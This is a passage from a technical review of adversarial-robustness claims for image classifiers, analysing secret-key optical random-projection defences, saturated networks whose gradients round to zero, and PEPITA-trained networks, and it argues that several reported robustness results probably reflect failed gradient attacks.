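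Researchers have labelled such defences differently. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, call their secret-key setting "gray-box" and say they do not address the white-box one. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) keeps the white-box label for a similar arrangement, on the grounds that its key meets both conditions. The paper also assumes that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key.

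"Gray-box" is the more accurate label for the optical defence, but it covers attackers of very different strength. An attacker may know only the distribution of U, have access to the OPU, or have an estimate of U.

### Knowing only the distribution

Suppose the attacker has the training data and knows everything except the entries of U. One standard approach is to treat U as a random variable, as *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) does with a secret string of bits that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker would draw many matrices R from the same distribution as U and average the resulting gradients.

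In this case, averaging achieves almost nothing. If g = W₃ᵀe is the error signal at the output of the OPU and the entries of R have unit variance, the average gradient at its input is

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\,2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(R^{*}\,(g\odot Rs)\big)\Big] = 2\Big(\sum_j g_j\Big)\, s$$

where R* is the conjugate transpose. This only pushes all the active inputs up or down together. The problem is that W₃ was trained for the outputs of U and makes no sense when combined with those of R.

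The attacker can fix this by training a new final layer for R. Cappelli and colleagues point out that only the classifier needs fine-tuning after a change of matrix, and an attacker can do the same on a simulated OPU. The resulting surrogate model has the same convolutional layers and W₁ as the target, but its U is R, which the attacker knows.

It should also behave much like the target. For two inputs s and s′ and a random row u with unit-variance entries, the average product of the two intensities is

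$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|u\cdot s|^2\,|u\cdot s'|^2\,\big] = |s|^2|s'|^2 + (s\cdot s')^2$$

The right-hand side depends on how many bits are on in each input and how many they share, but not on the particular random matrix. With 8,000 outputs, the actual average should be within a few percent of it. The final layer classifies images by these similarities, so two networks with different matrices should learn similar classifiers. Neither paper reports an attack that uses a surrogate with a different random matrix. ROPUST's transfer attack comes closest, but it uses the original classifier, which has no step function or random projection.

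### Querying the optical layer

Cappelli and colleagues say that U stays unknown even if an attacker takes over the computer connected to the OPU. In ROPUST, they add that an attacker with unrestricted access to the OPU "has to perform phase retrieval" to obtain U, that is, to reconstruct the phases that the camera loses. Even if this is true, an attacker doesn't need U to attack the network.

An attacker with access can send the current s through the OPU, flip one bit, send it again, and measure how the 8,000 intensities change. Repeating this for all 512 bits takes 513 projections and gives the effect of each bit at that point. Flipping one bit when about half are on changes a typical intensity by roughly a tenth, which a camera with 256 brightness levels should register. *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (2021) gives a speed of 1,900 projections per second. At that speed, PGD with 50 steps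 would need about 13 seconds of OPU time per image.

One can also recover the whole upper part of the network. Since s is real, the score of class c is a quadratic function of it:

$$\sum_j (W_3)_{cj}\,|u_j\cdot s|^2 = s^T Q_c\, s,\qquad Q_c = \sum_j (W_3)_{cj}\,\mathrm{Re}\big(\overline{u_j}\,u_j^T\big)$$

Here uⱼ is row j of U, written as a column. Each Q is a symmetric matrix with 131,328 distinct entries, one for every bit and every pair of bits. The scores are linear in these entries, so finding the entries only requires solving linear equations. The minimum of 131,328 projections would take 69 seconds. Because of camera noise, the attacker would need several times as many, which would still take only minutes.

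Even an attacker who can only send whole images and read the class scores could try this. The attacker knows the convolutional layers and W₁, so they can compute s for any image, and each query gives one equation per class. The attack needs about nine times as many equations as the 15,000 queries that Cappelli and colleagues allowed for a single image, but the same solution works for every image. This assumes precise scores and sufficiently varied bit patterns, and nobody seems to have tried it.

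### Estimating U by phase retrieval

The two papers concentrate on an attacker who reconstructs U. They cite a method from *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry* (Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues, 2019), which has a co-author at LightOn. That method builds on *Don't take it lightly* (Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues, 2019), which showed how someone who controls the input can recover the missing phases without knowing U.

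For a single row u of the random matrix, each input s maps to the point u·s in the complex plane, and the camera measures that point's squared distance from the origin. When the attacker sends the difference between two inputs, the camera measures the squared distance between their points. The attacker fixes the positions of a few reference inputs, called anchors, from their distances to one another, then locates all other points relative to them.

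Suppose the anchors are at 0, 3 and 4i, and that the squared distances from an unknown point y are 5, 8 and 5. Then

$$8 = 9 + 5 - 6\,\mathrm{Re}(y),\qquad 5 = 16 + 5 - 8\,\mathrm{Im}(y)$$

which gives y = 1 + 2i. Once the attacker has enough points with their phases, finding U is a linear problem. The mirrors can only be on or off, so Gupta and colleagues had to choose anchors whose differences from the other inputs are also ones and zeros.

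Cappelli and colleagues argue that this takes too long. For a matrix with about 10⁴ inputs and 10⁵ outputs, they estimate 72 minutes for a relative error of 32 percent and 19 hours for 8 percent. The 19 hours appears to be the 72 minutes multiplied by 16, since they assume that halving the error takes four times as long. Gupta and colleagues give more complete timings, measured on an OPU.

| Inputs × outputs | Time to compute the matrix | Error of an image reconstructed with it |
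|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 32,768 | 0.97 minutes | 10.2% |
| 4,096 × 65,536 | 6.15 minutes | 21.5% |
| 16,384 × 196,608 | 71.97 minutes | 32.0% |

The 32 percent is the error of a picture that Gupta and colleagues reconstructed using the matrix. That error also depends on how many camera pixels are available for each input, so it doesn't measure how accurate the entries of U are.

Both defences used layers far smaller than the quoted size. The matrix under attack has 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, so it has an eighth as many entries as the smallest matrix in the table, which took less than a minute to retrieve. Faster methods have appeared since. *Single-step transmission matrix retrieval for fast imaging through multi-mode fibers* (Ancora, Dominici and colleagues, 2021) cut computing time by a factor of ten and needed fewer measurements. *Efficient reference-less transmission matrix retrieval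 for a multimode fiber* (2023) reports 112.9 seconds for a matrix of 2,286 by 8,192, on 32 processor cores.

An OPU can take up to a million inputs. Cappelli and colleagues estimate that at that size U alone would fill 8 terabytes, which would make it much harder to retrieve. But a defender would have to build a classifier that makes good use of such a large layer, and Cappelli and colleagues haven't shown one.

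### How accurate must the estimate be?

In ROPUST, Cappelli and colleagues model partial knowledge of U by mixing it with an unrelated random matrix R:

$$U' = \alpha\, U + (1-\alpha)\, R$$

They also vary the share of columns that the attacker knows at all. Accuracy under APGD-CE falls as either quantity rises, in what they call a "sharp phase transition", so even crude knowledge of U seems to be enough for the attack to work.

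This may be because the estimate enters twice if the attacker computes the layer's derivative entirely from U′, once as an entry of the matrix and once in the product U′s. The cosine between the estimated and the true derivative is then about α²/(α² + (1 − α)²) when all columns are known.

| α | Relative error of the matrix | Angle to the true derivative | Share of the attack's first-order effect kept |
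|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 106% | 84° | 10% |
| 0.50 | 71% | 60° | 50% |
| 0.75 | 35% | 26° | 90% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 9° | 99% |

The last column uses the cosine estimate from the first section and assumes that the layers below preserve the angle. Most of the change happens between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. Even if the often-quoted 32 percent were the matrix's error, the attack would keep about 92 percent of its effect, so there would be little reason to spend 19 hours reducing the error to 8 percent.

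Cappelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that real phase retrieval only partly breaks ROPUST. In their experiments, accuracy under attacks using real phase retrieval was still higher than that of the original models. They explain that retrieval algorithms find a matrix that reproduces the OPU's outputs but may differ from U, which they consider a significant limitation for attackers.

Gupta and colleagues note that their method recovers each row of U only up to a constant phase and a possible complex conjugation. Neither affects |Us|² for any real input s, so the derivatives with respect to s are also unchanged. The retrieved matrix would look almost random if compared with U entry by entry, with an α near zero, but an attacker who used it throughout the backward pass would get the exact derivative. The attack could still fail if the code combined phases from one matrix with entries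 from another. Measuring how well the retrieved matrix predicts the effect of flipping a bit would be a better test than comparing it with U.

### Changing the secret

The optical matrix is easy to replace, as a secret should be. Changing the laser's wavelength produces a new one, and Cappelli and colleagues propose doing this regularly so that nobody has time to recover the current matrix. At the sizes they tested, however, an attacker might recover the new matrix before the defender has finished retraining the classifier, which is necessary after every change. ROPUST needed ten minutes for its whole module, and recovering the matrix would probably take less.

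A new matrix may not invalidate old adversarial examples. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which builds secret keys into convolutional networks, reports that an attacker with access can construct adversarial examples, but that these fail on a network with a different key. In the optical defence, however, the convolutional layers and W₁ can stay the same when U changes, and the new classifier relies on nearly the same similarities between images as the old one, so many examples would probably still work. One could test this by attacking one simulated OPU and trying the images on another.

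The optical defence doesn't meet the harder condition, that queries reveal nothing about the secret. It relies on extraction being slow, but the time required grows only slightly faster than the number of entries in the matrix. The hardware can also make extraction much easier. *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* notes that interferometric measurements remove the squaring and give the linear output directly, and *Hardware Beyond Backpropagation* (2020) describes an OPU modified to do this with holography. On such a device, an attacker could read U one column at a time by switching on one mirror after another.

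### Outside tests and the hardware today

No one outside LightOn seems to have published an attack on either defence. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes the first defence as hiding gradients and parameters, but doesn't test it.

The closest evidence comes from other analog hardware, chips that multiply by passing currents through a grid of memory cells. Their errors make the real network differ slightly from the attacker's copy. *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that this mismatch raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD by up to 35 points when the attacker didn't know about the hardware. Attackers who accounted for the hardware could get around this protection.

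Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran similar attacks on a real chip. Their attacker estimated each layer's weights from its recorded inputs and outputs, much as a phase-retrieval attacker would. Some robustness remained, which they attribute to random noise in the chip. Part of that noise changes with every computation, so the attacker cannot predict it from any estimate of the weights. The OPU applies the same matrix every time, so camera noise is its only protection of this kind.

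Testing the defences on the original hardware would now be difficult. In 2021, researchers could rent an OPU through LightOn's cloud service. In the December 2025 slides *Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications*, LightOn co-founder Daudet (2025) describes the company's turn to language models in 2021, which left the hardware as "internal R&D". *LIGHTON*, a profile of the company by its partner LuxProvide, refers to the cloud service in the past tense. But most of the experiments suggested here could be run in simulation, because U takes up about 33 megabytes at the size tested and the ROPUST ablations already ran on a simulated OPU.

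## Saturated networks whose exact gradients vanish

An attacker who knows every weight of a network and sends the error back through the transposed forward weights can still get no usable direction if the network is saturated. In a saturated network, units operate where their activation functions are almost flat. The backward pass multiplies these near-zero slopes together layer after layer, and the computer may round the resulting gradient to exactly zero. FGSM and PGD use the sign of the gradient to choose each step, so a zero gradient gives them no direction in which to change the input.

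### Training a network into its flat regions

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, based their defence on dendrites, the branched fibres through which neurons receive their inputs. Parts of a dendrite behave like switches, which limits how many inputs a neuron can simply add up. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to many small changes adding up, so switch-like networks might resist them.

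Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites directly. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l)$$

Here h is the input to unit i in layer l, and φ_c measures how far that input is from a flat part of the activation function. A ReLU is flat for all negative inputs, so its penalty is max(0, h). A sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is never completely flat, so its penalty is its slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). The penalty also applies to the logits, the class scores that the softmax turns into probabilities.

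They trained three kinds of network on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.25.

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.41% | 5.62% |
| Adversarial | 81.71% | 91.04% | 83.83% |
| Saturated | 94.43% | 94.59% | 98.45% |

The attack cost the saturated networks less than three points of accuracy, although they had never seen an adversarial example in training.

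Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks that targeted a particular wrong class, with no limit on ε. Adam usually succeeded against the ordinary network within ten steps, but on the saturated network it sometimes failed even after 30 million steps, for example at turning a 3 into a 7. L-BFGS, an optimiser that also estimates curvature, failed in most cases.

An unlimited attack that fails is a warning sign of gradient masking, but they took these failures as evidence of robustness. In another experiment, they blended an image of a 3 into an image of a 7 along a straight line, and the saturated sigmoid network's prediction changed partway, so an unlimited attack could have succeeded.

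Their explanation is that the network's output is flat, so an input can move a long way in pixel space before the probabilities change, and then they change abruptly. However, this kind of flatness has little to do with how far the input must move before that change. Multiplying all the logits of an ordinary network by 100 makes its probabilities much flatter away from the decision boundary but does not move the boundary.

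### Brendel and Bethge's reply

A few weeks later, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated networks and examined their gradients. In the sigmoid network, 98.2 percent of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9 percent of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. FGSM succeeded on 62 percent of the remaining images.

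To get a usable gradient, they made a softened copy of the sigmoid network by multiplying the input to each sigmoid by a small constant, the gain. They ran FGSM on this copy and tested the resulting images on the original network. The attack worked well with gains below about 0.001, where the gradient no longer had zeros. In the ReLU network the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the outputs of the last layer instead.

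| Network | No attack | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

These results also weaken another of Nayebi and Ganguli's explanations. They had found that saturated networks have heavy-tailed weights, many near zero and a few very large, and calculated that such weights make even a linear classifier harder to fool. Brendel and Bethge's networks had similar weights and still lost almost all their accuracy.

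Brendel and Bethge attribute the apparent robustness to numerical limits, but lowering the gain also evens out the hidden units' contributions to the gradient. Suppose two hidden units have inputs of 20 and 40. Their slopes are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the second unit contributes almost nothing to the exact gradient compared with the first, even if a perturbation of size ε could switch both. With a gain of 0.05, the inputs become 1 and 2, the slopes of the sigmoid are 0.20 and 0.10, and both units contribute substantially. A very steep sigmoid is practically a step function, and the softened one works much like the smooth stand-in of BPDA, except that Brendel and Bethge also used it in the forward pass. Repeating the ordinary attack in higher precision would separate the two effects, but they don't report this. Either way, the saturated networks they trained were not robust, since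 the adversarial images made with the lower gain also fooled the networks at their original gain.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not be certain that their attack would break the original networks. They also did not test a convolutional network, the type with the highest score. Nayebi and Ganguli do not seem to have published a reply.

### How a softmax gradient rounds to zero

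Suppose that there are two classes and that the correct logit leads the wrong one by Δ. The softmax gives the wrong class the probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}} \approx e^{-\Delta}$$

The gradients of the cross-entropy loss and of the squared error (half the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the label) with respect to the correct and the wrong logit are

$$\text{cross-entropy: } (-q,\ q), \qquad \text{squared error: } \big({-2q^2(1-q)},\ 2q^2(1-q)\big)$$

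The gradient is much smaller for squared error than for cross-entropy because it is also multiplied by the slope of the softmax, which is close to zero when the network is confident. At a logit lead of 5, the gradient's entries have a size of 0.0067 for cross-entropy and 0.00009 for squared error.

The computer calculates the probability of the correct class as 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). In single precision (32 bits), neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart, so 1 + e^(−Δ) rounds to 1 once e^(−Δ) is at most 2⁻²⁴. This happens when Δ reaches 24 ln 2, or about 17. From there on, one minus the computed probability is exactly zero.

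This weakens the attack but does not stop it. The computer stores q separately, and it can store numbers far smaller than 2⁻²⁴ if it doesn't have to add them to 1. At a lead of 20, the cross-entropy gradient comes out as (0, 2 × 10⁻⁹), so the attack direction includes the term that raises the wrong logit but not the term that lowers the correct one. If the input gradients of the two logits are equally long and perpendicular, this direction is 45 degrees from the true one and keeps about 71 percent of the attack's effect. The whole gradient vanishes only when q rounds to zero, at a lead of about 104. The squared-error gradient depends on q², so it vanishes at half that lead.

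| Number format | Lead at which the correct-class term of cross-entropy is zero | Lead at which the whole cross-entropy gradient is zero | Lead at which the whole squared-error gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 | 17 | 9 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 104 | 52 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 745 | 373 |

Real attacks can fail below the threshold of 104. Some hardware treats the very smallest numbers as zero, which lowers the threshold to 87, and small slopes in earlier layers can shrink the gradient further.

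Once every entry is zero, FGSM gives

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(0) = x$$

whatever the value of ε. PGD stays at its random starting point, so it tests the network only against random noise. Accuracy then barely changes as ε grows, much like the flat curve in Akrout's MNIST experiment.

Undefended networks can have leads this large. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled ovals on ballots from empty ones, an easy task on which networks become extremely confident. For one image, a 20-layer ResNet produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The lead of 97.8 makes q about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, and the computed gradient was exactly zero. For a similar image with a lead of 36.6, q was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was nonzero.

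### Attacking the logits

The most direct remedy is to leave out the softmax and attack the difference between the best wrong logit and the correct one. The input gradient of this difference doesn't shrink as the correct logit's lead grows. Mahmood and colleagues ran the same iterated attack with cross-entropy and with the logit difference on two ResNets. They had trained one on clear marks only and the other on both clear and ambiguous marks.

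| Training images | Loss in the attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results at 255/255 cannot be true worst-case accuracies. With the logit difference, one network has no robustness even at 4/255, while the other is still almost fully accurate at 16/255. Gradients can therefore vanish in robust networks as well as fragile ones. After the repair, a robust network's accuracy stays high at small ε but falls to zero when ε is large enough.

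Using logits helps only if the softmax is blocking the gradient. In Brendel and Bethge's sigmoid network, the hidden units below the logits were also saturated. In Bayesian networks, which average the probabilities from many random draws of the weights, using logits distorts the gradient, according to *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022).

An attack on the logits can also fail because it combines them badly. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examines a defence that trains a network with its logits divided by 100 and removes the division at test time, which makes the logits roughly 100 times larger. An older attack that used the gradients of these logits succeeded only 0.45 percent of the time, because it gave a change in a very unlikely class the same weight as a change in the most likely one. Carlini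 and Wagner used the gradients of the softmax output instead, and divided the logits by 100 again to keep those gradients from vanishing. With a few smaller changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4 percent of the images.

### Rescaling the logits

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change the network's prediction, so any adversarial example found on the rescaled network also fools the original. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* tried this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30 percent clean accuracy. Under PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, accuracy was 78.94 percent for every step size, and almost every gradient entry was zero. Rescaling the logits alone lowered accuracy sharply, and AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22 percent.

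About half of this network's apparent robustness therefore came from rounding. The rest remained under AutoAttack, which reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network to 44.04 percent at nearly the same ε.

The right constant depends on the size of the logits, which changes during the attack. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, so divide by the current lead and multiply by a factor recomputed at every step. This left the same defence with 40.12 percent accuracy after only 100 iterations. On fourteen other CIFAR-10 networks with the usual limit of 8/255, their loss lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points compared with cross-entropy, as it should if those networks are robust.

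Yu and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to rounding errors too, but rescaling could improve an attack even with exact arithmetic. Cross-entropy pushes the input toward all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities, and rescaling changes those proportions.

### Higher precision and other losses

Running the original attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help settle this, because it changes neither the network nor the loss. If accuracy drops, rounding had kept the attack from finding adversarial examples. If accuracy stays the same and the gradient is no longer zero, either the network is robust or its gradient is misleading for another reason, such as the steep sigmoids in the example above. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit models. For the distilled network, 64-bit precision would probably have kept the softmax gradient from vanishing on a typical image.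 The absolute values of its logits added up to 482 on average. The lead can't exceed that sum, and a 64-bit gradient doesn't round to zero until the lead passes about 745.

The attacker can also choose a loss that doesn't saturate. AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio loss divides the logit difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. The ratio needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues used only the numerator.

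Ordinary cross-entropy also works if the attacker targets a particular wrong class. The gradient with respect to that class's logit is its probability minus 1, which is close to −1 when the network confidently gives the correct answer. Nayebi and Ganguli's iterated attacks used this targeted loss and still failed, so the softmax was probably not the main obstacle. The saturated hidden units are a more likely cause, and changing the loss would not have helped with those.

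A tester can inspect the gradients before choosing a remedy. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) traced them through 50 steps of PGD on 500 images from each of three datasets. It found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10 to 30 percent of entries were smaller than 0.01. Such a result makes numerical failure unlikely, but another form of gradient masking could still explain high accuracy, so the tester would also need a gradient-free attack.

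## Networks trained by the PEPITA rule, attacked through their forward weights

Akrout never reported an attack on a feedback alignment network through its own transposed weights. Four years later, Tristany Farinha, Ortner and colleagues (*Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Robustness*, 2023) ran this kind of attack on networks trained by PEPITA, a different rule that also avoids weight transport. They criticise Akrout for sending the attacker's gradient through random matrices, and give their attacker every weight and the exact gradient. Some of their networks still lost almost no accuracy, even with perturbations large enough to erase much of a photograph.

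### Learning from a second forward pass

PEPITA stands for "Present the Error to Perturb the Input To modulate Activity". Dellaferrera and Kreiman (2022) designed the rule in *Error-driven Input Modulation* because feedback alignment still needs a backward pass, during which the network's activity has to stay frozen. They consider that biologically implausible, so PEPITA replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. In a network with one hidden layer, training on an image x goes as follows.

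1. Run the image through the network, store the hidden activity h₁ = f(W₁x), and compute the output error e = ŷ − y.
2. Multiply e by a fixed random matrix F, which has one row per pixel and one column per class, and add the result to the image.
3. Run the modified image x + Fe through the same weights, which gives a slightly different hidden activity, h₁ᵉʳʳ.
4. Change the weights by

$$\Delta W_1 = -\eta\,(h_1 - h_1^{err})(x + Fe)^T,\qquad \Delta W_2 = -\eta\, e\,(h_1^{err})^T$$

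The first update pulls the hidden layer's response to the original image toward its response to the modified one. This helps only if the network makes a smaller error on the modified image. F is random, so there is no reason to expect that at first, but training brings it about. To first order, the difference between the two passes is

$$h_1 - h_1^{err} \approx -(W_1 F e)\odot f'(a_1)$$

Backpropagation would use (W₂ᵀe) ⊙ f′(a₁) here, so PEPITA in effect replaces W₂ᵀ with −W₁F. Now suppose that the network sees the same image twice and makes the same error, and leave out f′ as before. The first update changes h₁ by about η|x|²W₁Fe. The next update to W₂ then contains the term

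$$-\eta^2 |x|^2\, e\,e^T (W_1F)^T$$

which pushes W₂ᵀ toward −W₁F. The forward weights adapt to the feedback, much as in feedback alignment, except that here the feedback also changes as W₁ does.

Because of the minus sign, the angle between the product W₂W₁ and Fᵀ grows during training. Dellaferrera and Kreiman measured it on MNIST and found that it rose from 90 degrees to about 120. They also proved the effect for linear networks under some assumptions. Subtracting Fe instead of adding it would have made the two matrices align.

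PEPITA-trained networks with one hidden layer classified 98.0 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with 98.6 percent for networks trained with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52.6 and 55.3 percent.

PEPITA's changes to its training images only weakly resemble adversarial training because they are tiny. With the scaling that Dellaferrera and Kreiman give for F, a typical MNIST pixel shifts by only about 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, even when the network is confidently wrong. Once the weights have become anti-aligned with F, the shift also tends to reduce the error, whereas an adversarial perturbation is meant to increase it.

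### Two directions from the error to the pixels

An FGSM attacker can now get from the output error to the pixels in two ways. Following Tristany Farinha and colleagues in writing e for the error signal at the output, the exact gradient and the shortcut through F give

$$\text{exact:}\quad x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(W_1^T\big((W_2^T e)\odot f'(a_1)\big)\Big)$$

$$\text{through } F\text{:}\quad x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(F e)$$

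Tristany Farinha and colleagues used the exact gradient for their attacks. They say that adversarial examples made with the feedback matrix F "would be too weak" and that the network could easily classify them correctly. They cite Akrout for this and don't measure it themselves. Akrout's experiments were on feedback alignment, so the claim about F is an extrapolation.

It may be only half right. F affects every update to W₁, unlike the unused matrix that can be found below the first layer of a feedback alignment network. If the angle of 120 degrees also held for the gradient of a single image, a step along Fe would make the network more confident in the right answer. In the worked example from the first section, the margin would rise from 1.5 to about 2.7. But a step along −Fe would be only 60 degrees from the exact gradient and would lower the margin by 1.18, half as much as a step along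 the exact gradient. The true angle is probably somewhat worse for the attacker, because the product W₂W₁ doesn't account for hidden units that are off for a given image and block part of the exact gradient.

Choosing the exact gradient was right in any case, and the first results show what it can do.

### The same rule at two learning rates

Tristany Farinha and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units and a softmax output, using a squared-error loss. They trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs similar to CIFAR-10's, in a hundred classes). PGD took 40 steps of size 0.1 with ε = 0.3. Every result is an average over five random seeds.

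For each rule and dataset, 50 learning rates were tried and the best network was kept. This was done twice, selecting first for accuracy on clean validation images and then for accuracy under attack. None of these networks was trained on adversarial examples.

| Data | Rule | Chosen for clean accuracy: learning rate | Clean | PGD | Chosen for accuracy under attack: learning rate | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
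| MNIST | Backpropagation | 0.123 | 98.58% | 2.50% | 0.378 | 94.22% | 92.72% |
| MNIST | PEPITA | 0.255 | 98.16% | 0.06% | 0.378 | 97.69% | 97.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Backpropagation | 0.051 | 90.52% | 1.96% | 0.273 | 44% | 23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PEPITA | 0.016 | 86.46% | 0.00% | 0.037 | 80.65% | 80.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Backpropagation | 0.008 | 57.05% | 0.00% | 0.039 | 10.00% | 9.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | PEPITA | 0.012 | 52.15% | 0.00% | 0.025 | 41.82% | 41.73% |
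| CIFAR-100 | Backpropagation | 0.035 | 27.54% | 0.00% | 0.180 | 9.08% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | PEPITA | 0.029 | 25.88% | 0.00% | 0.061 | 17.10% | 16.76% |

The tests on networks chosen for clean accuracy are the closest to the experiment missing from Akrout's work. PGD with exact gradients reduced the PEPITA networks' accuracy to about zero on all four datasets, slightly below that of the networks trained with backpropagation on two of them. Training without exact gradients gave the PEPITA networks no measurable protection at ε = 0.3.

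Tristany Farinha and colleagues base their claim of "intrinsic" robustness on the right-hand side of the table. There, PEPITA's accuracy under PGD is within 0.4 points of its clean accuracy on every dataset. But the rule, the architecture and the attack are the same as on the left, and the learning rate is only 1.5 to 2.3 times higher. On MNIST, going from 0.255 to 0.378 raised accuracy under PGD from almost nothing to 97.56 percent. (Both networks chosen for MNIST have a learning rate above 0.3, which the paper gives as the top of its search range.)

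The figure for backpropagation on MNIST jumped similarly, from 2.5 to 92.72 percent. This is higher than the 89.93 percent Tristany Farinha and colleagues got by training the same architecture with backpropagation on PGD examples. If these figures are right, changing the learning rate protects a network better than training it on the attack it will face, which seems unlikely.

An alternative explanation is that a high learning rate can produce networks on which PGD fails, and the search would then select those networks. Suppose that 48 of the 50 networks have sound gradients and score near zero under PGD, while the other two have useless gradients and score almost as high as on clean images. Choosing the network with the highest accuracy under PGD will always return one of those two. Uesato and colleagues described the same problem in designers who improve the measured loss instead of the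 worst case, but here an automatic search would do it without anyone intending it.

The backpropagation result on CIFAR-10 is a simpler example of the criterion's effect. A network that gives every image the same label is right on 10 percent of the images under any attack. Networks that had learned something scored about zero under attack, so the search selected a network that gave every image the same label.

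### What an attacker can do with ε = 0.3

On photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255, which is the default in Torchattacks. The paper doesn't state the pixel scale, but it follows the training scheme of Dellaferrera and Kreiman, who scaled their images from 0 to 1. If the images were also divided by the standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 pixels, about 0.25, an ε of 0.3 would equal about 19/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, still above the usual limit.

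An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn every value between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same mid-grey, which erases much of a typical photograph. If two photographs never differ by more than 0.6 at any pixel, the attacker can also turn either one into their average. The network can give this average only one label, so no classifier can be robust on both photographs if they belong to different classes. Pale or low-contrast images are likely to form many such pairs.

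PGD lowered the PEPITA network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.09 percentage points, or about one in 460 of the images it had classified correctly.

The drop is about as small as one would expect from random noise. If the gradient is zero, PGD with a random start adds only noise. A random start is the default in advertorch, the attack library that Tristany Farinha and colleagues used. In the worked example, uniform noise with ε = 0.3 typically moves the margin by about 0.06, compared with 2.35 for the exact gradient. So the results on photographs fit a failed attack much better than a robust network, although nobody has shown this directly. The MNIST results are less clear, since a network that treats each pixel as either ink or no ink could be quite robust at ε = 0.3.

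### Why a failed gradient might favour PEPITA

Even if the search selects for failed attacks, that doesn't explain why it found accurate networks with PEPITA and mostly useless ones with backpropagation. Tristany Farinha and colleagues report that at high learning rates the backpropagation networks either did not converge or did not learn. The squared-error loss may be the reason.

Under squared error, the small slope of a confident network's softmax shrinks the error signal, as in the previous section, even when the network is wrong. With two classes, if the wrong logit exceeds the correct one by 20, the signal that backpropagation sends down from the logits has entries of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. PEPITA leaves out the slope and uses the error e itself, whose entries are close to 1 in magnitude.

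If a high learning rate makes the logits very large early in training, a backpropagation network almost stops learning from its worst mistakes, while a PEPITA network keeps correcting them. The PEPITA network can therefore end up both accurate and saturated, and the attacker's gradient on a saturated network can round to zero, as in the previous section. Dellaferrera and Kreiman observed that PEPITA produces a much wider spread of output-layer weights than backpropagation, which is consistent with this explanation because larger weights tend to give larger logits.

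On this account, the feedback pathway matters because it lets the network learn where exact gradients have failed, which would hinder gradient attacks without removing adversarial examples. The paper doesn't report the size of the logits or how many gradient entries were zero, so this remains a hypothesis. One could test it by training the backpropagation networks with cross-entropy, which doesn't multiply the error by the softmax slope. If they too became accurate at high learning rates and seemed to resist PGD, the result could be explained without the alternative feedback.

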